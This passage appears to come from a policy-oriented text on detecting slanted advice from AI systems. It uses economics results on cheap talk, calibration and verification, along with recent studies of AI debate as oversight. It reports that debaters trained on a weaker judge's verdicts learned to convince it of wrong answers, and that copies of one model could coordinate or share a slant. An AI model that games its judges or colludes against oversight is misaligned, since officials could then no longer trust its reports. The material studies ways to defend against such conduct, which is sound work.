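Conditional slant is much harder to find. If a slant of 10 points appears in one case in ten, the overall average shifts by only 1 point, so d is 0.05 and the ministry needs more than 3,000 cases. If the ministry knows which topic to suspect, 31 cases on that topic are enough. If it doesn't, it can sort its cases into ten topics and test each one. Ten tests are more likely than one to produce a false alarm, so each test needs a stricter standard. With the false-alarm rate limited to 0.5% per topic, the ministry needs about 53 cases on each, or 530 in all. Officials should choose the topics before they look at the results, since almost any record contains some group of cases that looks slanted by chance.

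These figures assume that the cases are independent and the outcomes are measured accurately. Ten forecasts that all depended on the same recession provide little more evidence than one. If the measured outcomes are typically off by 20 points at random, the number of cases needed doubles. Measurement error in one direction is worse. If firms report only half of all injuries, an accurate forecaster will appear to exaggerate the harm, and more data will make the ministry surer of the wrong conclusion. The average error also cannot show whether a slant is strategic.

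### Why good calibration is weak evidence

Advice given as probabilities is often scored on *calibration*. A forecaster is calibrated if events it gives a 40% chance happen 40% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Checking calibration catches crude exaggeration. Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock's study of pundits, in which optimists gave a 65% chance to rosy scenarios that came true 15% of the time, and pessimists gave a 70% chance to bleak scenarios that came true 12% of the time.

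Passing the test is much less informative than failing it. The calibration score takes each figure the forecaster used, squares the gap between that figure and how often the event happened, and averages the results over all forecasts. Zero is perfect. Suppose dry and rainy days alternate:

| Forecast chance of rain | Calibration score | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0 | 0.25 |
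| 0% on dry days, 100% on rainy days | 0 | 0 |
| 10% on dry days, 90% on rainy days | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The forecaster who always gives 50% gets a perfect calibration score but tells people nothing about tomorrow, so the one who gives 10% and 90% is far more useful despite a worse score.

A deliberately slanted advisor can also be perfectly calibrated. The prosecutor in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example could assign a 50% chance of guilt to 60 of 100 defendants and a zero chance to the other 40, and exactly half of the first group and none of the second would be guilty.

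An advisor can even pass a calibration test without knowing anything. In 1998, Foster and Vohra proved that a forecaster who chooses partly at random can be calibrated in the long run whatever the weather does. They treat forecasting as a game against an opponent, Nature, that picks the weather to ruin the forecaster's score. If the forecaster knew the probabilities Nature was using, he could round them, report them and be calibrated. A standard theorem about games in which one side's gain is the other's loss then implies that he can do as well without knowing them, by using a single randomised rule that works against every sequence of weather.

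Sandroni extended this in 2003 to every test that ends after a fixed number of forecasts and rarely fails a forecaster who knows the true probabilities. An ignorant forecaster can pass any such test with the same high probability. Keeping the test secret doesn't prevent this, because a secret test is equivalent to one drawn at random from known tests.

Some tests avoid this problem, but according to *Manipulability of Future‐Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008), they must use predictions that depend on data nobody has yet observed. *A Nonmanipulable Test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) constructs one. It requires the forecaster to supply a complete theory in advance, with a probability for every possible history, including those that never happen. No human advisor could write this down, and a test of this kind may take an extremely long time to expose an ignorant forecaster.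 An AI system could come closer to supplying such a theory, because officials can ask it about thousands of hypothetical histories.

The strategies that these theorems say a forecaster could use may take enormous computing power. Fortnow and Vohra devised a quick test that an ignorant forecaster could pass only by factoring large numbers, and much of modern encryption relies on that being infeasible. Still, a developer that trained a model to maximise its calibration score would reward uninformative forecasts along with real knowledge. Instead of setting a pass-or-fail test, another line of research examines whether an expert will accept a contract that pays according to outcomes, as in *Testing Experts Who Can Learn* (2023).

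### Comparing the records of two forecasters

Testing becomes much more powerful when a ministry has forecasts from two advisors. *Comparative Testing of Experts* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) shows that if one advisor knows the true probabilities, a simple test can identify which one within a fixed number of periods. The test compares the probabilities each advisor gave to the events that took place.

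Suppose one system gives each of 20 chemicals an 80% chance of being harmful, and another gives each a 50% chance. Every harmful chemical multiplies the odds in favour of the first system by 0.8/0.5, or 1.6, and every harmless one multiplies them by 0.2/0.5, or 0.4. If 16 turn out to be harmful, the odds are 47 to 1 in favour of the first system. Closer forecasts take more cases to tell apart. If the systems give 40% and 30%, and 40% is right, it takes about 130 cases to reach odds of 20 to 1.

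*A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (2019) explains that an uninformed forecaster can escape detection only by keeping its forecasts close to the informed one's. This is reassuring for a ministry, because a slanted system that has to forecast almost as well as an honest one can't mislead it much on the questions the ministry scores.

Feinberg and Stewart (2008), in *Testing Multiple Forecasters*, get a similar result with a test they call cross-calibration. They look at the periods in which one expert put the chance of a rise in unemployment at 40% and the other put it at 30%. Unemployment can't have risen in both 40% and 30% of those periods, so if the disagreement recurs often enough, at least one expert must fail. An expert who knows the true probabilities passes whatever the others do, while an ignorant one fails except in a set of cases that is small in a technical sense.

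When checking for slant, the direction of the systems' disagreements matters as well as which system was right. If one system's advice about an industry is repeatedly more optimistic than the other's, and outcomes keep matching the less optimistic advice, the ministry has learned that the first system leans in the industry's favor.

Both results need at least one informed forecaster. Olszewski and Sandroni proved that when no forecaster knows the truth, each can produce false forecasts that pass a comparative test meant to pick out an expert who does. Feinberg and Stewart's stricter version almost never passes two uninformed forecasters at once, but it fails some informed ones. Two AI systems that learned from the same text may share a slant, in which case comparing them won't reveal it.

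### Scoring advice on policy

Weather forecasters learn the outcome the next day, but a ministry that regulates an industry may wait years, and by then it will probably have replaced the AI system. Even a small update can make the record of past advice an unreliable guide to the current system. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which it later withdrew, made the model much more flattering, so a score from March would not have described the system officials were using in late April. Changes to the operator's instructions or to the documents the system can search can have the same effect.

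A record of past advice usually doesn't show what would have happened if rejected options had been approved. Suppose 70 of 100 new pesticides are safe, and a system that favours a rival product recommends that a ministry approve only 40 of these. Every pesticide it recommends proves safe, so its record looks perfect, and nobody discovers that the ministry rejected 30 safe ones. A slant toward approval would be easier to detect, because harmful pesticides would reach the fields. Grok's forecast that Venezuelans would celebrate Maduro's capture could be scored only because the United States captured him. If the advice had put Trump off the operation, no outcome would have shown whether it was right.

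The decision can also change the outcome. If a system warns that 100 people will be injured without tighter rules, and the ministry tightens the rules and 40 are injured, the warning looks exaggerated even if it was right. To avoid this, officials can ask for a separate forecast for each option before they decide, then score only the forecast for the option they choose. They can also ask about results that arrive sooner, such as next year's compliance costs. This gives them more forecasts to score, but a system could be accurate about next year's costs and still slant its advice about long-term harm.

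A recommendation such as "set strictness at 50" can't be scored directly, because it combines a forecast with a judgment about how much injuries matter compared with jobs, and only the forecast can be checked against an outcome. Ministries that want a usable record therefore need to get numerical forecasts with dates and store them alongside the prompt and the model version.

### Replaying one model on past cases

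Unlike with a human advisor, a ministry can run a fixed version of an AI model on hundreds of old decisions whose outcomes are already known. Collecting the 785 cases from live advice would take 39 years, but running the model on that many old decisions might take an afternoon. The ministry can choose the topics it worries about most, include past high-stakes decisions, and start each case afresh so that the model can't learn from its earlier scores.

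When the developer releases a new version, the ministry can run the same cases again and compare the answers. Detecting a shift between versions takes fewer cases than detecting a slant by checking advice against outcomes, because the quirks of each case affect both versions and largely cancel out. Suppose errors scatter by 20 points, but two versions' answers to the same question differ by only about 8 points at random. Detecting a 4-point shift between versions then takes 31 cases, whereas detecting a 4-point slant against outcomes takes 196. Comparing versions cannot reveal a slant that both share.

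The main weakness of a replay is that the model's training data may include how the cases ended. Its "forecast" of a failed drug or a banking crisis may then repeat the known outcome, which makes its record look accurate and unslanted. Suppose a model has a slant of half a standard deviation but repeats the known outcome, without slant, in half the cases. The average shift falls by half, and the ministry needs about 126 cases instead of 31 to detect the slant. The problem gets worse if the model can search for what happened, or if someone wrote the case file with hindsight.

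Officials can reduce the risk that the model already knows how a case turned out by using cases that ended after its training data did, though there will be few of these and they will cover only quick outcomes. Unpublished files are better, and most ministries have plenty. Officials can also first ask the model what happened in each case and drop the ones it can answer, but this misses outcomes that influence its estimate even though it doesn't report them. Changing names, places and dates makes a case harder to recognise, but it may also remove the details that trigger a conditional slant. A model that favours its developer's industry, for example, might not slant its advice about a disguised firm in an invented country.

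## Comparing several advisors

Officials compare advisors whenever they paste the same question into a second chatbot. Unlike replaying old cases, which works only if the ministry knows how they ended, this works on questions that are still open. A second opinion helps most when the advisors lean in different directions and make different mistakes, but AI systems from different companies often make the same mistakes.

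### Two advisors that lean the same way

In *A Model of Expertise*, Krishna and Morgan (1999) added a second advisor to Crawford and Sobel's model. Both advisors know the state exactly, and everyone knows both advisors' biases. The first advisor sends a message, the second hears it and sends its own, and then the decision maker acts.

In one example, both advisors want stricter rules than the ministry does, the first by 2.5 points on the ministry's 0-to-100 scale and the second by about 11.

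| Whom the ministry consults | Ministry's loss | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Only the less biased advisor | 0.0083 | 9 points |
| Only the more biased advisor | 0.0332 | 18 points |
| Both, neither knowing about the other | 0.0081 | 9 points |
| Both, each knowing about the other, with both messages affecting the decision | 0.0247 | 16 points |

Adding the second advisor makes the advice worse in the last row because its agreement doesn't show that the first advisor's report is accurate. Suppose the harm is 50 and the first advisor reports 52. The second wants 61, so it confirms the exaggeration. The first advisor knows this and can exaggerate without being contradicted. As with a single advisor, only vague messages remain credible, and they have to be vaguer than if the ministry consulted the first advisor alone. Krishna and Morgan concluded that when both biases point the same way,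 the ministry should listen to the less biased advisor and ignore the other.

Adding a second advisor can do harm even when that advisor has its own evidence. In Migrow, Park and Squintani (2025), *The Choice of Political Advisors*, a leader and her advisors each hold one yes-or-no clue about the state. In the simplest case, where all the clues are equally good, a single advisor's report moves the leader's estimate by 25 points. An advisor that wants to move the estimate by less than half of that, 12.5 points, does better to tell the truth, because a lie would overshoot. With two advisors, each report moves the estimate by only 20 points, so the limit falls to 10. An advisor with a bias of 11 points is therefore truthful as the only advisor but stops being truthful when a second is added. Migrow and colleagues found that a leader may do best to drop a loyal but poorly informed advisor to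 keep a well-informed one truthful.

Both results require advisors that have information about each other and adapt to it. A chatbot in a fresh session has no information about whether the official has asked another one unless she mentions it. If she doesn't, her situation is closer to the third row of the table, where the second opinion adds little but does no harm. She loses that advantage if she pastes one system's answer into another and asks for comments.

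### Two advisors that lean in opposite directions

Opposite biases are much more useful, because each advisor has a reason to object when the other goes too far. Suppose the first advisor leans toward leniency and the second toward strictness, by 12 points. In Krishna and Morgan's equilibrium, the ministry adopts the first advisor's figure unless the second names one at least 24 points higher, twice the second advisor's bias, in which case it adopts the second figure.

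If the harm is 50 and the lenient advisor reports 50, the strict advisor, which wants 62, has no reason to object. Accepting 50 leaves it 12 points short, and the lowest figure it could get by objecting, 74, is 12 points too high. If the lenient advisor reports 45, accepting leaves the strict advisor 17 points short, while objecting gets it 69, only 7 points too high. So it objects, and the lenient advisor ends up with much stricter rules than if it had told the truth.

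The lenient advisor therefore reports the harm exactly whenever it is below 76. Above that point, an objection would need a figure over 100, so there is no threat of one. The ministry learns only that the harm is above 76 and chooses 88. Its expected loss is 0.24³/12, or 0.0012, which is a typical error of 3 points, compared with 19 points if it had only the strict advisor. The size of the lenient advisor's bias makes no difference, so even an advisor that would be useless alone can restrain the other.

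The ministry does need to know the strict advisor's bias. If it assumes 12 points and the true figure is 8, the lenient advisor can report 46 when the harm is 50. The strict advisor wants 58, which is equally far from 46 and from the 70 it could get by objecting, so it accepts. In general, if the ministry misjudges the bias by 4 points, its decision is off by 4 points, still a small error compared with 19.

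The method fails when both advisors are extremists, meaning that each wants to move policy by at least half the scale. Krishna and Morgan call this the "crossfire effect", after an American television programme that set a right-winger against a left-winger. Pairing an extremist with a moderate can help, but only if the moderate speaks second. The order also determines where the advice is vague. If the lenient advisor speaks after the strict one, the ministry gets vague advice about low levels of harm instead of high ones. The published version, *A model of expertise* (2001), allows a longer debate with rebuttals, which may let the ministry learn the exact level of harm, whatever it is.

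### Decisions with two parts

When the US House of Representatives discussed the Clean Air Act in 1977, supporters of tighter limits talked about health and the environment, while opponents talked almost only about jobs. *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Battaglini, 1999) uses this case to introduce decisions with more than one dimension. In its simplest example, each advisor disagrees with the decision maker about only one dimension, so the decision maker believes each advisor about the other one.

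The method also works when the advisors' biases overlap. Suppose a ministry has to set emission limits and workplace safety rules, and the right levels are 60 and 30. Advisor A wants both 10 points stricter. Advisor B wants only the emission limits 10 points stricter. The ministry asks A for the right emission level and B for the sum of the two levels, then subtracts to get the safety level.

| Reports | Emission limits | Safety rules | A's loss | B's loss |
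|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest (60 and 90) | 60 | 30 | 200 | 100 |
| A adds 5 | 65 | 25 | 250 | 50 |
| B adds 5 | 60 | 35 | 125 | 125 |
| Both add 5 | 65 | 30 | 125 | 25 |

Each advisor's loss is the squared distance between the decision and what that advisor wants. If A exaggerates the emissions figure, the safety figure falls by the same amount, and A cares about both equally, so lying makes it worse off. If B exaggerates the sum, only the safety rules become stricter, which B doesn't want. Each advisor can move the decision only in a direction that doesn't benefit it.

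Battaglini (2002), in the published version of *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, stresses that this works however large the conflict of interest is. It depends on the advisors leaning in different directions. If both wanted the same mix of changes, say 10 points on each dimension, the ministry could not separate them.

The ministry must also know those directions. If it is wrong about them, the size of the bias matters again. If A is really biased toward only 5 extra points on safety, it gains by adding 2.5 points to the emissions figure. If its true biases are 100 and 50 points, it gains by adding 25. A ministry that buys two commercial AI systems usually knows neither direction, although it may be able to guess them from each developer's business.

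### Collusion between advisors

The last row of the table shows why the advisors might collude. If both add 5 points, both are better off than if they had been honest. But the deal isn't stable, because once B has added 5, A does better by adding only 2.5. B then does better by cutting its own exaggeration to 2.5, and so on until both are honest. Battaglini proved that this happens whenever losses are squared and the advisors can talk beforehand but can't bind themselves.

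Two AI systems with the same developer might not meet that last condition. If training has given both the same objective, neither has a reason to back out, and the ministry in effect has one advisor that sends two messages. Copies of one model could coordinate without communicating, since each could work out what the other will answer.

Other ways of combining advice are more open to collusion. Suppose two advisors both lean toward strictness and report separately, and the ministry adopts the lower of their two figures. If one is honest, the other can't gain by exaggerating, because the ministry will adopt the honest figure, which is lower. So it is an equilibrium for both to be honest. But if the harm is 50 and both report 52, neither gains by switching to the honest figure, as long as both want the ministry to adopt a figure of at least 52.

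### When advisors make small mistakes

Adopting the lower figure also fails if advisors sometimes make mistakes. Suppose the second advisor occasionally misreads the evidence and reports a figure that is far too high. The first advisor's figure is then the lower one and decides the outcome, so the first advisor gains by exaggerating it. In every other case its exaggeration has no effect, so it has reason to exaggerate every time.

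Battaglini found the same weakness in every single-scale equilibrium in which both advisors tell the whole truth. These equilibria rely on the ministry punishing advisors whose reports contradict each other, which no longer makes sense if honest mistakes can cause contradictions. His two-part method still works when advisors make such mistakes. The advisors answer different questions, so their reports can't contradict each other and the ministry never has to punish anyone.

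Ambrus and Lu (2013), in *Almost Fully Revealing Cheap Talk with Imperfectly Informed Senders*, showed that a ministry can create artificial dimensions on a single scale if the scale is long enough compared with the advisors' biases. The ministry could adapt their idea by dividing its scale into 100 bands, numbered 00 to 99. The first advisor reports the last digit of the band's number. The second adds the two digits and reports the last digit of the sum. For band 47, the reports are 7 and 1, because 4 + 7 = 11, and no other band fits both reports.

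Neither advisor can shift the answer by a small amount. If the first wants 50, an honest report of 7 leads the ministry to conclude that the band is 47. Reporting 8 instead would lead it to conclude 38, and reporting 6 would lead it to conclude 56, both of which are further from 50. Any lie moves the result by at least 9 points, so both advisors are honest if their biases are below 4 points. The ministry then learns the state to within a point, whereas one advisor with a bias of 4 would leave it with a typical error of 11 points.

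This scheme works if an advisor is usually exactly right and occasionally quite wrong, but it fails if two advisors always differ slightly. If the first places the harm in band 47 and the second in band 48, they report 7 and 2, and the ministry concludes that the band is 57. Ambrus and Lu handle such errors with an impartial mediator or a second round of messages, under further conditions. AI systems routinely differ by a few points on any estimate, so a ministry shouldn't use the simple version.

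### Getting advisors to admit their bias

Most of these methods work only if the ministry knows how its advisors lean. It could ask them, but a single advisor has no reason to answer honestly. Suppose the ministry thinks its advisor's bias is either 4 or 12 points. If the bias is 12 and the advisor admits this, it can convey only "low" or "high", and its loss is 0.0496. If it claims a bias of 4 instead, the ministry accepts more precise messages from it, and its loss falls to about 0.023.

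Bhattacharjee, Ghosh and Shekhar (2024) proved in *Communicating Bias* that no choice of later conversations solves this problem when there is only one advisor. The ministry could reward a confession of strong bias by listening more closely afterwards. But a mildly biased advisor will falsely confess to strong bias for a smaller reward than a strongly biased one needs to confess truthfully.

When two advisors compete for one job, both may reveal their biases truthfully. Each discloses its bias before learning the state of the world, and the ministry then hires one of them. The disclosure affects an advisor's chance of being hired as well as the conversation that follows, so the ministry has a second way to influence the advisor. The result holds only under certain conditions, including that advisors strongly prefer being hired. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found an example in which the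 ministry is better off than it could be without the disclosures.

AI developers that compete for a government contract are in a similar position, because a developer that loses the contract also loses its influence on policy. But a developer can only disclose slant that it knows about. If its model picked up a slant by accident, competition at most gives the developer a reason to look for it.

### Whether several AI systems count as several advisors

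Officials who consult five chatbots may get fewer than five independent opinions, because different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured this overlap across more than 350 models. In one dataset, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. In another dataset, with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

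Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. A parallel study by Goel and colleagues, which Kim and colleagues cite, found the same pattern with a different measure. Replacing a weak model with a better one may therefore make a ministry's panel of AI advisors less diverse.

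An agreement rate doesn't directly show how much a second model adds. Kim and colleagues' third dataset is more useful for this because it provides a correlation. Twenty models rated how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions, and the researchers rated some of the pairs by hand. The models' deviations from the human ratings typically had a correlation of about 0.65. The true figure may be lower, because an error in a human rating would make all the models appear to make the same error.

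The correlation determines how many independent advisors a panel is worth. If n advisors have errors of the same typical size and every pair has correlation r, averaging their answers reduces random error as much as averaging this number of independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With five models and a correlation of 0.6, this is 5/3.4, or about 1.5.

| Number of advisors | Worth if r = 0 | Worth if r = 0.3 | Worth if r = 0.6 |
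|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| Any number | no limit | at most 3.3 | at most 1.7 |

If each model's error is typically 20 points, the average of five independent models would be off by about 9 points. If the models' errors have a correlation of 0.6, the average would be off by about 16. An official who treats the five as independent will be much too confident in their average, and adding more models barely helps.

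### What a comparison of AI systems can reveal

A slant that all the systems share is worse than correlated error, because averaging doesn't reduce it. Suppose the right strictness is 60 and three systems recommend 47, 50 and 53. The gaps between them are small, and they would be the same if the right strictness were 50 and the systems had no common slant. As in the paired-prompt tests, subtracting one answer from another removes whatever they have in common. AI systems that agree closely may therefore be accurate, or they may share a large slant.

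Disagreement between advisors is more informative than agreement. If one system recommends 40 and another 64, at least one of them is off by 12 points or more, though officials can't tell which from the gap alone. They can then ask both systems for their evidence and look for where the answers start to differ.

Correlated errors do make it easier to find a slant that only one system has, for the same reason that two versions of one model are easy to compare. Suppose each system's error is typically 20 points and the ministry is looking for a 10-point difference between two systems. It would need about 63 questions if the errors were independent, but only about 25 if their correlation were 0.6. The ministry can make this comparison without knowing the outcome of any question.

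This makes comparison a good test for some kinds of conditional slant. Comparison might show, for example, that one system is consistently 14 points more lenient than another, but only on data centres, which its developer builds. Rival developers often have different interests, which brings the ministry closer to Krishna and Morgan's case of opposite biases. On rules for AI, though, all the developers may prefer leniency. Their systems could then share a slant, and the ministry would have to compare them with an advisor from outside the industry to detect it.

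### Debates between AI systems

A ministry could have AI systems argue in front of an official instead of comparing two finished answers. Irving and colleagues proposed this in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two systems defend opposing answers, and a less-informed judge decides which is right. Researchers usually compare this method with "consultancy", in which a single system argues for one answer and the judge can ask it questions.

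Two studies from 2024 shaped early opinion. Khan and colleagues found that debate helped weaker judges when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't. When Kenton and colleagues removed that advantage, judges no longer did consistently better with debate than on their own. Studies of this period often compared debate with a single advocate who was told to defend the wrong answer half the time, and *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) concludes from them that judges do worse with such an advocate than with a debate. This is a fair test of protection against a hostile advisor, but weaker evidence about an advisor that usually means well.

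*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the largest recent tests, with 507 people. The questions were about little-known developments in science and technology, and the researchers arranged for about half of the participants to start with a false belief about the subject. Participants chose between two statements, read an exchange and chose again. In the debates, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each made three arguments of up to 100 words. The researchers also had other AI models judge the same kind of exchange, without first giving them any beliefs.

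| Judge | Format | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People | Single advocate | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Single advocate | 84.4% | 76.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | Debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

People learned something from the debates but, on average, not from a single advocate. The advantage is smaller than it looks, because the debate group started 10 points lower than the single-advocate group and finished only 9 points higher. An accuracy of 57.6% is also not much better than tossing a coin. An official with an important decision to make could treat a debate of this kind as a reason to investigate further.

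The judges' confidence helped to separate correct verdicts from incorrect ones. Three-quarters of those who were at least 85% confident after a debate were right, though they made up only about 28% of the sample. Combining several people's verdicts also helped. When the researchers gave more weight to the confident verdicts, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Group discussion after the debate did not improve accuracy further.

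Delegating the verdict to a cheaper AI model looks risky. Debate made GPT-5.2 a better judge, but it didn't help most of the other models and made Gemma-3-4B much worse. Larger panels of AI judges weren't significantly more accurate either, as we would expect from the formula for correlated advisors. When three copies of one model discussed a debate, an outnumbered judge gave in 26% of the time when it was right and 18% of the time when it was wrong. In panels of different models, outnumbered judges gave in more often when they were wrong.

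### When debate fails

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) investigated when debate works. One model solved a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. No model had to defend an answer it had not chosen, so the single advocate used for comparison was more honest than in earlier studies.

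Adding the critic raised the judge's score by 14 to 16 points in three of five combinations of models, on a scale of 0 to 100 that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. Most of the gain came from rejecting wrong solutions that the judge would otherwise have accepted. The critic made no measurable difference in the other two combinations.

In the successes, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the failures, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge treated the objections as evidence in themselves and checked less once it had them. With only five combinations, this explanation is plausible but not established. It does suggest that an official who receives a critical second opinion should pick out its most specific objection and check it.

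Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference in these experiments, but in Krishna and Morgan's theory, rebuttal can make full revelation possible. The two results are compatible because the theory concerns advisors that choose their words strategically and know exactly how the decision maker will respond, while Elasky and colleagues' models had no stake in the outcome beyond their prompts. For ordinary use, one independent critique probably gives most of the benefit with less work.

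The weakest judges may do better when advisors cooperate than when they debate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models worked through their disagreement step by step instead of arguing. Compared with debate, this improved results by 6.3% on average for the weakest judge but lowered them by about 3% for stronger ones. The method seems less suitable when the concern is slant, since two systems with the same slant could resolve their disagreement without removing it.

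Debaters can also learn to win without being right. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems using only the verdicts of a weaker AI judge. When the model only presented solutions, it learned to convince the judge of wrong ones, and its accuracy eventually fell. Training the model to act as a critic too kept the judge reliable for much longer, and the model's best accuracy rose from 72.6% to 74.7%.

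That success depended on limiting each critique to 150 words. Without a limit, critiques kept getting longer, and the critic won almost every debate because the judge was biased toward long answers. An official who reads two AI-written cases should set the same length limit for both, although a tight limit may exclude a complicated but correct objection.

All of these experiments used questions with a known right answer, mostly in science, programming or mathematics. Their results are a guide to debates about the factual claims behind a policy option, but not to debates about how much each consequence matters.

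Debate does little against a slant that both debaters share. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports that models argue more convincingly for positions that match their own beliefs. If two models both lean toward leniency, the one assigned to argue for strict rules may make a weaker case, and leniency may win what looks to the judge like a fair contest. Both debaters may also leave out the same option. If they argue only about inspections and voluntary standards, an official will not learn from the debate that a tax on the industry was possible.

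## Checking advice when checking is costly

A debate can leave an official unsure which side is right, and sometimes the only way to find out is *verification*, which means checking a particular piece of advice against the facts. This takes time or other resources. At the ministry, an analyst might need a day to redo a briefing from the original sources. Few ministries can do that for every briefing, so they have to choose what to check and how often. Their choice also affects the advice if the advisor or its developer expects checks.

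### Checking only the convenient claims

The economic study of this problem began with Townsend's *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (1979). In his model, only the owner of a firm knows what it earned, unless somebody pays to verify it. Suppose earnings can be anywhere from 0 to 100, and the owner owes an investor 50. If the owner pays 50, the investor has no reason to audit the firm. If he says he earned only 30, the investor pays for an audit and takes whatever the firm earned. An owner who earned 80 gains nothing by claiming 30, because the audit would find the rest. This is an ordinary debt contract, and Townsend suggested that the cost of verification is one reason such simple contracts are common.

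The investor checks only the claims that suit the owner, and a ministry can likewise check only the claims that suit its advisor. Suppose the advisor always wants the loosest possible rules. The ministry commits to checking any claim that the harm is below 80 and accepting any report that it is higher. After a report above 80, it sets a strictness of 90, the middle of the remaining range. It also sets 90 if a check shows that a claim was false, so the advisor can't gain by understating the harm.

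The best threshold depends on the cost of a check. If t is the threshold and c is the cost, measured in the same units as the ministry's squared error, the total expected loss is

tc + (1 − t)³/12

The ministry does best to verify every claim below a threshold t, where 1 − t = 2√c and c is the cost of a check. If a check costs as much as a 10-point error in strictness (c = 0.01), the ministry should verify every claim below 80 (t = 0.8). If it costs as much as a 30-point error, the ministry should verify only claims below 40. Once a check costs as much as a 50-point error, the ministry should verify nothing.

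### Which advisor to check

Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2014), in *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification*, studied a decision maker with several advisors who all want the same prize. For example, a ministry might have money for one project while three agencies use AI systems to argue for their own. Under the best rule, the ministry names one agency as the favourite in advance and sets a threshold. If both rivals report values below the threshold, the favourite gets the money without a check. Otherwise the ministry checks the agency that reports the highest value and funds it only if the check confirms the report.

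Suppose each project's value is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and a check reduces the ministry's payoff by 8 points. The threshold is then 40, because when the best rival reports exactly 40, the ministry does equally well on average with or without a check. If it funds the favourite unchecked, it gets 50 on average. If it checks the highest report instead, the favourite wins 60% of the time with an average value of 70, and the rival wins 40% of the time with a value of 40. That averages 58, or 50 after subtracting the 8 points for the check.

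No agency gains by exaggerating under this rule, because a false report either changes nothing or triggers a check that it fails. But the ministry has to check before it pays. In *Optimal Allocation with Ex-post Verification and Limited Penalties*, Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk (2017) studied a decision maker who learns the truth only after awarding a prize and can take back only part of it. With few competitors, the best rule still favours the highest claim but restricts the range of claims at both ends. If the ministry treats every claim above 85 as 85, nobody gains by inflating 90 to 99.

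Errors in the checks are a further difficulty. In *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification*, Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat (2026) looked for ways to get people to report their own performance honestly with as few checks as possible. They found this much harder when the checks were noisy.

### How a chance of exposure changes the message

Even an unreliable check can have a large effect on cheap talk. In *Lies and consequences*, Balbuzanov (2019) modeled a decision maker who notices a false message with a known probability p. He found that when the two sides' interests partly agree, complete honesty can be an equilibrium even if p is below one half.

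Even a small p can be enough to keep the earlier advisor, which has a bias of 12 points toward strictness, from lying. Without detection, it can convey only "low" or "high", which leaves the ministry with a typical error of 19 points. Suppose the ministry now believes every report unless it notices a lie, in which case it chooses whichever end of the scale is further from the report. If the harm is 50 and the advisor reports 62, it avoids a loss of 0.0144 if the lie goes unnoticed. If the ministry notices, it sets the strictness to 0 and the advisor loses 0.62², or 0.38. This lie leaves the advisor worse off on average if p is above 4%. A p of 7% is enough to make every lie worse than the truth for the advisor, whatever the harm is, so the ministry learns the exact harm.

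This result depends on the harsh response. If the ministry ignored a false report and chose 50, an advisor that wanted 50 would lose nothing by being caught. An official would also find it hard to defend abolishing all rules just because an AI system had overstated the harm by 12 points.

Detection helps less if the two sides have no common interest. *Bayesian Persuasion with Lie Detection* (Min and Ederer, 2025) cites a 2018 study of this case by Dziuda and Salas. Suppose the advisor always wants the strictest possible rules, and the ministry's only response to a lie is to revise its estimate of the harm. The table gives an equilibrium of this game for different detection rates.

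| Chance that the ministry notices a lie | The advisor lies when the harm is below | Highest strictness the ministry will set | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50 | 50 | 29 points |
| 10% | 49 | 51 | 28 points |
| 30% | 45 | 55 | 27 points |
| 50% | 40 | 60 | 24 points |
| 80% | 25 | 75 | 16 points |

With a 50% detection rate, an advisor that knows the harm is below 40 claims that it is above 60. The ministry sets a strictness of 60 if it misses the lie and 20, the average of the states in which the advisor lies, if it notices. When the harm is exactly 40, the advisor therefore expects a strictness of 40 whether it lies or tells the truth. Between 40 and 60, the advisor tells the truth and the ministry believes it. Above 60 the advisor is also truthful, but the ministry can't tell these reports from the lies it has missed. As with the trust region, the ministry therefore responds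 too weakly to honest warnings of serious harm, never setting a strictness above 60.

### When better detection changes nothing

Min and Ederer model an advisor that can commit in advance to how often it lies, like the prosecutor in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example. In that example, 30% of defendants are guilty, and the prosecutor does best by reporting all of them as guilty, along with three in seven of the innocent. Exactly half of the reports of guilt are then correct.

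Suppose a fact-checker now flags each false report with probability q. If the prosecutor changed nothing, an unflagged report of guilt would become more reliable than the judge requires. He can therefore lie more often, until an unflagged report is again right exactly half the time. The share of innocent defendants he reports as guilty rises to

3 / (7(1 − q))

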